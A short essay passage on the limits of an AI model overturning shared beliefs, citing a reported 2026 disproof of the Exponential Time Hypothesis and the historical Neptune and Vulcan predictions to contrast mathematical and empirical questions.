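In mathematics, text and logic can be enough to correct a shared error. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If outside experts confirm the disproof, a model will have overturned a shared belief without observing anything.

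Empirical questions are harder, because existing observations may fit several explanations. In the 19th century, astronomers noticed that Uranus strayed from its predicted path. They inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune in 1846. They used the same reasoning to explain Mercury's orbit and predicted another planet, Vulcan, but never found it because the fault was in Newton's theory. For a model trained on everything published by 1860, Vulcan would have been a well-supported prediction. The model could perhaps have listed other explanations and proposed observations to distinguish between them, but astronomers would still have had to make those observations.
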